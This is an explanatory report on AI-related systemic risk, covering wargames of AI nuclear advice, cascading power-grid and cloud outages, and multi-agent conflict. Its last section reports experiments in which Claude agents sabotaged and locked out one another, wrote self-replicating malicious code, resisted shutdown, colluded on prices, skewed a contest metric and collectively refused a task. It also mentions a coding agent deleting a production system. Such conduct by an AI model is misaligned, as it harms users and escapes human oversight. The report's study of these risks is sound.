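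Smaller tests have found that a model's advice can also depend on the language it reasons in and the country it represents. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 decide whether to destroy a missile battery in a crowded district. It struck in 10 of 12 runs when it played the United States against China, but never when the countries' names were swapped. Fitoussi's test is informal, and a related bias did not appear in the larger Opus 5.5, but two governments that use the same model still can't assume they are getting the same advice.

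### The missing human comparison

An AI adviser adds to the danger only if its advice is worse than what human advisers would have given. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison in *Human vs. Machine*. They recruited 214 national-security experts, divided them into 48 teams and gave them a simulated crisis between American and Chinese vessels near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models played the same game separately, each simulating a whole team. Players could recommend actions from diplomacy to invasion, but nuclear weapons were not an option.

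GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions at rates similar to the experts', compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models were less like the experts by this measure. Of the human teams that made de-escalating choices in the first round, 65% made aggressive choices in the second, compared with 73% to 86% for the models.

Payne describes the study by Lamparth and colleagues as showing that language models were significantly more aggressive than humans. Lamparth and colleagues say only that the models can be more aggressive. The result depended on the model and on how the researchers prompted it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became more aggressive, and closer to the experts, when they first simulated a discussion among team members, which implies that their answers without the discussion were milder than the experts' choices.

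The simulated discussions were poor substitutes for real ones. Players rarely disagreed, and describing all of them as strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the results. In a real meeting, one stubborn dissenter can stop a bad decision. If an AI adviser simulates a meeting, a leader may wrongly believe that the options have been debated.

There appears to be no comparable study of current models and nuclear decisions, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare theirs with. Human players are also an imperfect standard because they know nobody will die. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so people seem to be more careful in reality than in at least some games. The same might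 be true of AI advisers if the humans they advise are careful, but wargames played only by models can't test this.

### What armed forces do, and what states have promised

Armed forces already use language models, but little is public about how. Rivera and colleagues cite a 2023 report that the US Department of Defense was testing five language models for military planning. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) includes an image from a 2023 promotional video by the software company Palantir, in which a language model supports battlefield decisions. In mid-2025, the Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That December, it opened a platform giving its staff access to commercial AI models.

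Payne says armed forces use AI for logistics, intelligence analysis and decision support. There appears to be no public evidence that a language model advises any leader on using nuclear weapons, but such systems would be secret, so this is weak evidence that none does. An AI system could also influence the decision indirectly, for instance by summarising intelligence for the human advisers.

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have pledged, in varying terms, to leave any decision about nuclear use to people: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the commitment together in November 2024. The two exceptions are Israel, which has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and North Korea. Seven of the eight models that Jensen and colleagues tested chose nuclear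 options most often when advising North Korea.

These pledges rule out a machine that launches missiles on its own authority, but they still allow one to give a president confident, mistaken advice. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) argues that AI should add to human judgement and not replace it, but it can be hard to tell from outside which is happening. A state technically keeps its pledge even if its leader approves whatever the AI adviser recommends.

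Researchers know little about how often leaders would do that. Psychologists use the term automation bias for trusting a machine too much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Both groups decided whether to accept advice from an algorithm or a human analyst when identifying military targets. Training seemed to make the cadets more likely to use the advice appropriately, although the study can't prove this. Identifying a target is also much simpler than deciding whether to start a nuclear war.

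### From a crisis to a nuclear strike

AI advice would cause a nuclear strike only if several events happened in sequence. The probabilities in this table are invented, and each is conditional on the events in the rows above it.

| Step | Invented probability | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A serious crisis begins between two nuclear-armed states this year | 5% | History |
| Leaders on both sides receive AI advice | 50% | Very little public evidence |
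| At least one leader receives more aggressive advice than human staff would have given | 20% | The wargames and benchmark, in part |
| That leader follows the advice | 30% | A few studies of simpler decisions |
| The other side's response leads to nuclear use that would not otherwise have happened | 5% | The wargames, weakly |

Multiplying these gives an annual probability of 0.0075%, or about one in 13,000. If the resulting war killed ten million people, the expected toll would be 750 deaths a year. If a serious crisis without AI advice had a 1% chance of ending in nuclear use, the risk without AI would be one in 2,000 per year, and AI advisers would increase it by 15%.

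The experiments mainly inform the probability of the third step. Raising that probability from 20% to 95% would raise the total to about one in 2,800. If it stayed at 20% but leaders followed aggressive advice only 3% of the time, the total would fall to one in 130,000. Even a perfect measurement of how models behave would therefore leave most of the uncertainty, which comes from what people do with the advice.

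The table also includes only cases in which AI makes things worse. But an AI adviser might persuade an angry leader to wait, or recognize a false alarm. In the benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation in 58% of its answers, though it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model. If AI advisers prevent more strikes than they cause, their added contribution is negative. Nobody can tell whether they do without a good comparison with human advisers. This uncertainty seems a better reason for doubt than the lack of a precedent.

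### What a model developer could do

Developers can influence how their models behave in these games. GPT-4-Base used nuclear weapons about 20 times per simulation, while the GPT-4 released to customers never used them. But training doesn't guarantee restraint. GPT-5.2 was cautious in most of Payne's open-ended games but much less cautious when it faced a deadline. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that no current method can verify that a model in military use won't make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

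A developer that makes its model safer and more restrained might also lose customers to a more aggressive model. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 lost every match against the other models, partly because they learned that it was unlikely to retaliate. The rules exaggerated this effect, but a general who saw the same pattern would probably choose a different adviser.

Some governments wouldn't need the developer's cooperation. GLM and DeepSeek, the two models that recommended nuclear threats most often in the benchmark, are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. A developer can't monitor or update copies on a military's own computers. Even with the most advanced closed models, secrecy may prevent the developer from learning how the armed forces use them.

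Developers could refuse military customers. Rivera and colleagues reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all prohibited military uses of their models at the time. OpenAI removed its explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and both OpenAI and Anthropic later signed contracts with the Department of Defense. California law gives them little reason to reconsider those contracts, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

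A developer can measure its own model's advice fairly cheaply. It could run the experiment that League and Dawson propose, and add deadlines, false alarms and rival companies' models. It could also check how consistently the model answers the same prompt. In the benchmark, all five runs agreed on 72% of escalation prompts for Gemini but only 25% for DeepSeek. A military customer would have good reason to want these results before relying on the model, and the developer could publish them without revealing secrets.

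A developer could also train its model to flag recommendations that rest on a single unconfirmed report and to explain how a defensive move might look to the other side. This would make it more likely that someone questions a false alarm, as Petrov did in 1983. The model would not have to favour peace over its user's interests, so a government would have less reason to reject it.

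## Cascading failures in power grids and cloud computing

A cascade is a failure in which each part that fails makes other parts more likely to fail. Power grids have failed in cascades many times, and investigators have recorded in detail how the failures spread and what damage they did, whereas nobody has seen an AI adviser help to start a war. Cloud computing services, which rent out computing power from large data centres, can fail in a similar way to power grids.

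Simpler automatic equipment spread most of the large failures on record. None of these failures began with AI agents, but agents are starting to take over some of the work that equipment does.

### Ohio, August 2003

Electricity flows along every path open to it. If one power line shuts down, its load moves instantly to the remaining lines and may overload some of them.

A cascading power failure began in northeast Ohio on 14 August 2003. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the first major lines failed after touching trees that the utility FirstEnergy had not trimmed. FirstEnergy's computers had also been failing since 2:14 p.m.

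At 4:05:57, an important line called Sammis-Star also shut down, although nothing had touched it. Protective relays disconnect a line when they detect a short circuit. Sammis-Star's relay did this by dividing the line's voltage by its current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so a low result normally indicates one. Sammis-Star was carrying so much current at such a low voltage that the result was similarly low, and the relay, working as designed, disconnected the line even though it had no short circuit.

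Over the next five minutes, relays with similar settings disconnected another 13 important lines. By 4:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had stopped supplying the grid. The blackout covered an area with about 50 million people, from Michigan to New York and Ontario.

The relays mattered mainly because they acted so fast. One overloaded line in Ohio had lasted 20 minutes at 160% to 180% of its normal load before it failed. The Task Force concluded that if the other lines had stayed in service that long, operators might have noticed the problem and disconnected some customers to save the rest. It called the relays a "common mode of failure" that sped up the cascade. The 2003 blackout was therefore partly a cascading failure and partly a common-mode failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a component, model or input.

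The cascade stopped partly because electrical disturbances weaken with distance, and denser networks to the south and west absorbed them. The failing lines also cut the unstable area off from its neighbours. Inside that area, most of New England kept its power because it generated enough to match its demand.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The blackout that hit mainland Spain and Portugal at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025 spread through excessive voltage. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes it as Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years and the first of its kind.

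Many power plants help hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, a part of the electrical flow that affects voltage but delivers no useful energy. If the voltage rises too far, a plant disconnects to protect itself. It then stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises further and more plants disconnect.

According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), plants producing 355 megawatts (MW) disconnected near Granada at 12:32:57. Plants producing another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, followed a second after that by 928 MW across five provinces. By 12:33:21, all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

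The automatic defences disconnected customers, which helps when a grid has too little generation but could not stop a cascade of excessive voltage. Spain had equipment that could have absorbed more reactive power, but staff had to switch it on by hand, and only about 58% of its capacity was in use at 12:32.

More automation would therefore probably have helped in Spain, whereas in Ohio the automatic relays acted before anyone could intervene. ENTSO-E found no single root cause. Among other problems, Spain's maximum allowed voltage was close to the level at which plants disconnected, and many plants had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the system's needs.

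### Deaths and costs

| | North America, 2003 | Spain and Portugal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the affected area | About 50 million | About 55 million |
| Duration | Up to 4 days, with rolling blackouts in parts of Ontario for more than a week | About 10 hours, and longer in places |
| Estimated cost | $4 billion to $10 billion in the United States | €400 million to €1.6 billion in Spain |
| Confirmed or estimated deaths | About 90 excess deaths in New York City | 8 confirmed deaths, and about 167 excess deaths in Spain |

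Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated excess deaths in New York City by comparing deaths during the blackout with deaths from 1987 to 2005, allowing for weather and season. Accidental deaths rose by 122% and deaths from disease by 25%, or about 90 more deaths than expected in total.

The Spanish figure is less certain. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over three days (range 28 to 300) and found no clear increase in Portugal. Their estimate for Spain over the full week was only 72, with a range that included zero. It may have been lower because some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. An earlier estimate by García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*,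 was similar to the three-day figure, at 147, but its range also included zero. The two studies differ on who was most at risk, with García-García and colleagues finding the clearest increase among people aged 65 to 84, and Konstantinoudis and Riou among those aged 85 and over.

Estimates of the cost to Spain also differ by a factor of four, and only the highest exceeds $1 billion. A business lobby put the cost at €1.6 billion ($1.82 billion), according to Insurance Journal (2025). The government's upper estimate was €800 million, according to Catalan News' *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (2025). The bank CaixaBank used card payments and cash withdrawals to estimate a cost of nearly €400 million, according to The Brussels Times' *Blackout cost Spain €400 million* (2025).

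Both blackouts probably passed California's threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, though the evidence is stronger for the 2003 blackout. The costs are harder to compare with California's threshold of $1 billion in property damage because they consist largely of lost business, which is arguably not property damage. Spoiled food does count as property damage, and the Spanish meat industry alone estimated losses of up to €190 million from thawed stock and other problems.

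Neither blackout came close to OpenAI's threshold. If everyone in the 2003 blackout area had faced the same risk as New Yorkers, about 560 people would have died, well short of 2,000. The highest estimate of the American cost, $10 billion, is a twentieth of $200 billion.

A blackout meets California's single-incident requirement more easily than a financial crisis does, because it has a clear beginning and often spreads within minutes. But the law covers only the kinds of conduct it lists, which would exclude a blackout that began with AI agents doing their ordinary work.

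### Why small changes matter near the tipping point

Suppose each failure directly causes λ further failures on average. These add up in the same way as the insulin agents' orders, so if λ is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

1/(1 − λ)

The total is 2 when λ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. The same formula describes code that copies itself from one computer to another.

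The expected total rises faster as λ approaches 1. Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the total from 2 to about 2.2, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 10 to 20. A grid can therefore become steadily more fragile for years with little visible effect, and then a similar change can make its failures far larger.

Cascades also vary widely around the average. If the number of failures that each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent random events, 41% of cascades stop at the first failure when λ is 0.9, and 37% do when λ is 0.99. Most incidents would look much the same in the two systems, although the average cascade is ten times as large in the second. A record of small incidents is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

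With λ at 1.1, a cascade can grow until it runs out of parts to knock out, but about 82% of cascades would still die out by chance.

In real grids, λ changes as a failure spreads. In 2003, lines failed slowly for an hour, and the system settled after each loss. Failures sped up sharply just before 4:09, and the cascade ended about three minutes later.

Records of past blackouts suggest that grids often operate fairly close to the tipping point. In 2004, Benjamin Carreras, David Newman, Ian Dobson and Bruce Poole published an analysis of 15 years of North American blackouts. They found that blackout sizes roughly followed a power law, so very large blackouts are rare but much more common than if failures were independent.

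For illustration, suppose that a blackout ten times as large is ten times as rare. For every 1,000 blackouts that each affect 10,000 people, there would be 100 that affect 100,000, ten that affect a million and one that affects ten million. Each group would affect ten million people in total, so the largest blackout would affect as many people as the 1,000 smallest combined. The pattern must end somewhere, since no blackout can be larger than its grid, but there have been too few very large blackouts to tell exactly where.

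Carreras and colleagues suggested that economic pressure keeps grids near this point. While a grid is reliable, demand grows and its owners have little reason to pay for spare capacity. After a large blackout, they invest in more, and the process starts again. If that is right, AI agents could make cascades worse simply by being good at finding and using spare capacity.

### Two programs at Amazon

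Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, had a long outage in October 2025 because two of its own programs interfered with each other, according to its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Many other services depend on DynamoDB, a database, and look up its address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. One program regularly writes plans for which addresses to list, and three independent copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, carry out the plans. AWS ran three copies so that the system would keep working if one failed.

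Late on 19 October, two of the copies got in each other's way:

1. The first enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then began to apply it unusually slowly.
2. The second enactor applied a much newer plan and finished quickly.
3. The first enactor, still relying on its earlier check, replaced the newer plan with its old one at DynamoDB's main address.
4. The second enactor began its routine clean-up of old plans and deleted the one that was now in use.

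This left DynamoDB with no address. The remaining records were too inconsistent for any enactor to repair, so engineers had to fix them by hand.

Hammond and colleagues would call this miscoordination, since both enactors had the same goal. Each enactor's steps made sense on their own, and testing one enactor alone would not have revealed the flaw.

Restoring DynamoDB's address took about two and a half hours, but the outage lasted more than 14. The system that manages AWS's physical servers has to check in with each one every few minutes, and those check-ins failed while DynamoDB was unreachable. When DynamoDB came back, so many servers needed attention at once that requests expired before the system could complete them, and retries lengthened the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers limited new work and restarted some of the machines.

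The recovery caused another problem. Automatic health checks began testing new servers before their network settings had arrived. Healthy equipment failed a check, dropped out of service, then passed the next check and returned. This repeated switching overloaded the health checks, which led the system to remove more capacity. Engineers stopped the cycle by turning off the automatic removal.

Heise's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours. CyberCube, a firm that models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses at $38 million to $581 million. Even the upper figure is below California's $1 billion threshold, although uninsured losses were probably larger.

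AWS switched off the planning program and the enactors worldwide until it could fix them. It also decided to limit how much capacity the health checks could remove, much as a stock market's circuit breaker limits a fall in share prices.

### The CrowdStrike update

The worst computer outage of 2024 spread differently, through a faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent to computers running Windows on 19 July. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and researchers at the University of California, San Diego later found signs of disruption at 759 American hospitals.

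This was a common-mode failure, because the same update crashed all the computers, rather than one crash causing another. In the cascade formula, λ between machines was close to zero, but there were 8.5 million first failures. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. That protected computers that had not yet received it, but staff had to repair many of the others one at a time.

The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. As in California, this was mostly lost business. The total is several times California's figure and about 2.7% of $200 billion.

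The two kinds of failure need different defences. CrowdStrike could have sent the update to 1% of its customers first and waited an hour. A staged release would have done less to prevent the AWS failure, which depended on rare timing. Agents that run on one model could fail in both ways, since an update could change all of them at once and their reactions could then set off a cascade.

### Data centres that leave the grid together

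The clearest documented link between AI and grid failures is the data centres that run AI. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, investigated an early case in its January 2025 *Incident Review*.

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a piece of equipment failed on a power line in a part of Virginia with many data centres. The line's controls tried to reconnect it several times from each end, because most faults are temporary. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another brief dip in voltage, for a total of six in 82 seconds.

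Many of the data centres had controls that counted such dips and typically switched a site to its own backup power after three within a minute. The site then stayed on backup power until staff reconnected it to the grid by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid almost simultaneously. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centres.

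Losing that much demand at once raises both voltage and frequency. Operators brought the voltage back to normal, and no harm followed. Still, this was an interaction failure between two sensible automatic systems, one that retries a power line three times from each end and one that disconnects a data centre after three dips.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., reported that a broken line in Northern Virginia led data centres using 2,970 MW to disconnect. The loss of their demand disturbed the voltage, which led data centres using another 1,099 MW to disconnect. This second wave was 37% as large as the first. If more waves had followed, each 37% as large as the one before, the total would have reached about 4,700 MW, but there were only two. PJM restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes.

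Data centres disconnect from the grid together partly because companies reuse the same designs from site to site, according to POWER Magazine. Designers choose cautious settings because switching to a battery costs a data centre almost nothing, while losing power to its computers is very expensive.

PJM (2026) described these disconnections in November as "serious threats" to the grid. It already serves about 10,000 MW of large computing sites and forecasts up to 30,000 MW more by 2030. The July event involved demand equal to 38% of the present total. If the same share of the resulting 40,000 MW disconnected, PJM would lose about 15,000 MW of demand, or 15% of everything it was supplying on the morning of the July event. Carbon Brief's *What we do – and do not – know about the blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025) reports that Spain lost around 15,000 MW of generation in five seconds. The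 comparison is only a rough indication of scale, because losing demand is a different problem from losing generation and future data centres will not all be in one place.

PJM has proposed requiring large computing sites to stay connected through ordinary disturbances. Existing sites would get at least a year to comply. NERC submitted a separate proposal to the federal energy regulator the same month (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

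AI contributes to this risk through its demand for electricity, not through any agent's decisions. The data centres also do plenty of other computing, and the controls that disconnect them from the grid are simple. Testing a model before release would reveal nothing about the risk, but a developer that builds or rents data centres could insist on less sensitive settings for those controls.

### Agents that buy electricity or run servers

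Agents could affect the grid more directly through demand response, in which customers use less electricity, or use it at another time, when supply is short. Utilities already turn down customers' thermostats remotely. AI agents could do the same for electric cars, heat pumps and factories, and in most cases this would make the grid more reliable.

The danger comes from many agents acting at the same time. If 500,000 agents each started a 7-kilowatt car charger when the night rate began, demand would jump by 3,500 MW within seconds. Since 2022, British rules have required new home chargers to wait a random time of up to ten minutes by default, which would slow the same increase to about 350 MW a minute. Owners can override the delay, so an agent with the same access might do so too to lower the bill.

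Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, explore a scenario in which AI agents help to run a smart grid, one that uses digital communication to balance supply and demand. They identify four patterns:

- Trading agents copy one another and make electricity prices volatile.
- Agents learn to keep prices high without an explicit agreement.
- Different types of agents interact in ways that make the market chaotic.
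- Agents develop their own forms of communication.

Darius and colleagues also warn that a mistake in a decentralised, AI-driven grid could cause a widespread blackout. Their study is exploratory and based on scenarios, so it is better evidence of what could go wrong than of how likely that is.

The first three patterns concern the market, and a volatile price doesn't by itself cause blackouts. Grid operators check whether the lines can carry the power that traders have sold, and they can overrule the market in an emergency. But market behaviour can contribute to shortages. During California's electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001, companies including Enron manipulated the market, and the state had rolling blackouts. Agents that learned to withhold supply, without anyone telling them to, could have a similar effect.

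The main cloud providers already sell agents that investigate faults and suggest or make repairs. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that an AI coding tool had been involved in a 13-hour interruption to one AWS service the previous December, after it chose to delete and rebuild the system it was working on. Amazon blamed an employee's incorrect access settings. On either account, a single agent made the damaging change, so the incident was not a failure of interaction between agents.

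A cascade between agents is still hypothetical, but one could start like this. Suppose a cloud provider has three equal regions, each running at 60% of capacity. If one fails and customers' agents move all its work to the other two, those rise to 90% and keep working. If all three had been running at 70%, the remaining two would rise to 105% and fail as well. An agent told to cut costs might raise the load from 60% to 70% and save money every day until the first region failed. Human engineers could make the same mistake, but they would probably move the work more slowly and so have time to stop before the other regions were overloaded.

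Agents could also prevent cascades. In Ohio, more than an hour passed between the start of FirstEnergy's computer problems and when the cascade became unstoppable. In that time, an agent might have noticed the faulty data and warned the operators. The Task Force also thought that automatically disconnecting some customers in northeast Ohio might have kept the failure from spreading. AI could therefore lower λ on balance, but there is no good estimate of its net effect yet.

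### If the power stayed off

The usual reply to fears about blackouts is that the power comes back. In July 2012, a cascade cut power across a part of India where more than 600 million people live, and most of the supply returned within a day. After its 2025 blackout, Spain had restored about 99% of demand by 7:00 the next morning. The protective equipment that spreads a cascade also makes it easier to reverse, because it disconnects lines and generators before they are seriously damaged.

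Recovery comes too late for some people, however, and their number grows the longer an outage lasts. *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* describes how the 2003 blackout stopped lifts and the pumps that supply water to buildings of more than six floors. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, when over two million New Yorkers lost power, some for much longer than in 2003, patients missed dialysis and more people suffered carbon monoxide poisoning. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* links such poisoning to generators and cooking appliances used indoors.

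Many people depend on electricity to stay alive at home. According to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*, 7.6% of the city's households include someone who uses electric medical equipment. Nursing homes are vulnerable too, even with trained staff. After Hurricane Irma in Florida in 2017, deaths within seven days were roughly 25% higher in nursing homes that lost power than in those that did not, according to *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*. Hospitals have generators, but these need fuel deliveries, and so do the backup pumps at many waterworks.

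By a rough calculation, a blackout affecting 50 million people would reach OpenAI's threshold in about a week, when it had caused 2,000 deaths. During the 2003 blackout, New York had about 90 excess deaths among eight million people over two days, or about 5.6 per million per day. That rate would mean about 280 deaths a day among 50 million people. Economic damage would take longer to reach the threshold of $200 billion. It would take 40 days even if the entire $10 billion cost of the 2003 blackout came from its first two days.

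The true death rate would probably not stay constant. It could rise as fuel and medicine ran out, or fall as governments moved vulnerable people elsewhere. It would also depend on the weather. In February 2021, a severe winter storm in Texas left millions of people without power and heating for up to several days. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm, many from hypothermia. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas reported early estimates of $80 billion to $130 billion in losses, which is close to OpenAI's threshold.

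Outages that last for months usually follow physical destruction. Hurricane Maria wrecked Puerto Rico's grid in 2017, and some residents waited almost a year for power. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in the first six months, though the hurricane also damaged roads, homes and clinics. An interaction failure that left the equipment intact would be much easier to repair. For an interaction failure to cause an outage that long, it would probably have to destroy many large transformers, which can take more than a year to replace. Protective relays are designed to prevent such damage.

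A shorter delay of several days is more plausible, because operators restarting a grid have to bring back supply and demand together, in small steps. NERC warned after the 2024 event that large data centres could cause problems if they reconnected in an uncontrolled way, and AWS's servers overwhelmed the system that managed them when they all needed it at once. Thousands of agents returning to work after an outage, each with a backlog, could overload a recovering system in the same way. Developers could reduce this risk with little effort by making their agents wait a random time before resuming and slow down when a service stops responding.

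## Claude agents that fought over a shared computer

Power relays and cloud programs interfere with each other by accident, but AI agents can also do it on purpose. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) described Claude agents that sabotaged one another after receiving incompatible instructions for the same piece of software. This happened on test computers and hurt nobody. But some of the agents wrote code that copies itself, and code of that kind did about $10 billion of damage in 2017.

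### Three instructions for one server

Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model a computer each and access to a shared fourth computer, which ran a server program written in Python. Each copy had to rewrite the program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic let them work for four hours and ran the exercise 120 times per model. The models included Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, listed very roughly from least to most capable.

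Agents from every model soon decided that somebody was deliberately obstructing them. They undid one another's work and protected their own, then escalated to repeatedly shutting down rivals' programs, locking rivals out of the server, and disguising their own code as something harmless or as a rival's. Some wrote self-replicating malicious code. Anthropic saw such fights consistently but does not report how many runs went that far.

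The agents correctly concluded that somebody was obstructing them, but they misjudged the reason. As with the two AI advisers in the nuclear crisis, each side's defensive moves looked to the other like proof of hostility. This conflict would not have arisen with an agent tested alone, because it would have had nobody to suspect.

How the fights ended depended heavily on the model. In 98% of Mythos 5's runs, all three agents eventually agreed to a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force, with one agent locking the others out, or were still unsettled after four hours. In some runs, all but one of the agents gave up. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

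The Mythos models often locked their rivals out before agreeing to a truce, and Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents removed their malicious code, left written apologies and asked for a human to step in. If the server had held a hospital's patient records, the cleanup and apologies would not have helped anyone who needed a record during the fight.

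Some truces also left users worse off. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to a performance contest between their versions of the program. In one, the agent writing in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losers conceded and dropped their users' instructions. That is much better than sabotage, but in a real company two of the three users would have ended up with a program they hadn't asked for, and nobody would have approved the decision.

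### Agents that think alike

Anthropic also found agents behaving too similarly. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate versions of a project the same name. In another, Anthropic asked a group to create something impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects then ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

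This matters more when agents share something scarce. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents quickly set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, about one in 20,000.

Similar agents also collude easily. Anthropic had between three and eight agents compete to sell goods they all bought at the same wholesale price. When the agents could communicate privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't communicate directly, they still matched prices to the penny by watching the public listings. The trading algorithms that Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated had to learn to avoid competition by trial and error, whereas the Claude agents with a private channel began colluding almost at once.

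Groups of agents can also reach wrong decisions together. In one test, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, while each decisive fact for the better one was known to only one agent. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, but groups of the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

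Making agents less trusting of the group would help here only if they knew whom to trust. Otherwise, the distrust that protects them from a liar would also make them ignore a colleague who has the decisive fact. In another test, an agent relied on reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

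But groups of agents could also work well together. Anthropic asked 45 agents to search 15 open-source software projects for security flaws, gave them a shared forum and had them check one another's findings. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws while producing 27 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model writes. Agents working separately found 21 in 6.5 million tokens. The group did better partly because it could search more widely. In the code that the separate agents were told to search, the two methods were about equally efficient. But both methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so each found some that the other missed. The agents in the group also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

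The agents did worse when their work depended on one another's. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building an online fantasy game, and the games were consistently bad. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared program, but few were accepted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most clashes by rarely editing one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files extensively and still got most of its changes accepted.

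### Two episodes in Anthropic's own research

Anthropic set up the fight over the server deliberately, but two episodes in its August Risk Report happened by accident during other research.

In the first, Anthropic asked several Mythos 5 agents to solve maths problems and mistakenly gave them the same files, tools and usage allowance. Some agents shut down others that were using the shared resources, while trying to avoid being shut down themselves, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic did not explain how the agents did this. A shortage of resources led to the conflict, even though nobody had given the agents conflicting instructions.

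In the second episode, the agents cooperated. Anthropic had asked a group of them to find training data that would make a model misbehave but would not look suspicious to a human reviewer. One agent became uncomfortable with helping to evade safety monitoring and wrote its objection in the group's shared notebook, and others followed its example. 凤凰网 describes the result as a collective refusal, while Mowshowitz describes a partial one, in which the agents kept improving known methods but would not invent new ones. No person noticed for three days.

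Mowshowitz has some sympathy for the agents, since one might want an AI to question the task of inventing ways to corrupt a model. The way the refusal spread is more worrying than the refusal itself, because a single note changed what a whole group did, and a harmful idea might spread the same way.

### What NotPetya did

Self-spreading code has already caused harm far beyond its apparent target. On 27 June 2017, hackers working for Russian military intelligence used an update to a Ukrainian accounting program to release the NotPetya malware. It copied itself between computers without human help and made their contents unreadable. It demanded a ransom, but paying would not have recovered the files. Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia the following February, according to Fortune (2018). Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that Russian computers had been infected too.

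Maersk, the Danish shipping company, was one of NotPetya's worst-hit victims. Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* reports that it lost nearly all of its computer infrastructure worldwide. The attack disrupted loading and unloading at 76 ports, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware*. About 90% of world trade travels by sea, and Fortune's *Global Shipping Giant Maersk Is Reeling From the Ransomware Fallout* (2017) reported that global shipping was still feeling the effects two days later.

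The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion. According to a list from *Wired* magazine, the drug company Merck lost $870 million, FedEx lost $400 million and Maersk lost $300 million. The six companies on the list lost about $2.3 billion in total.

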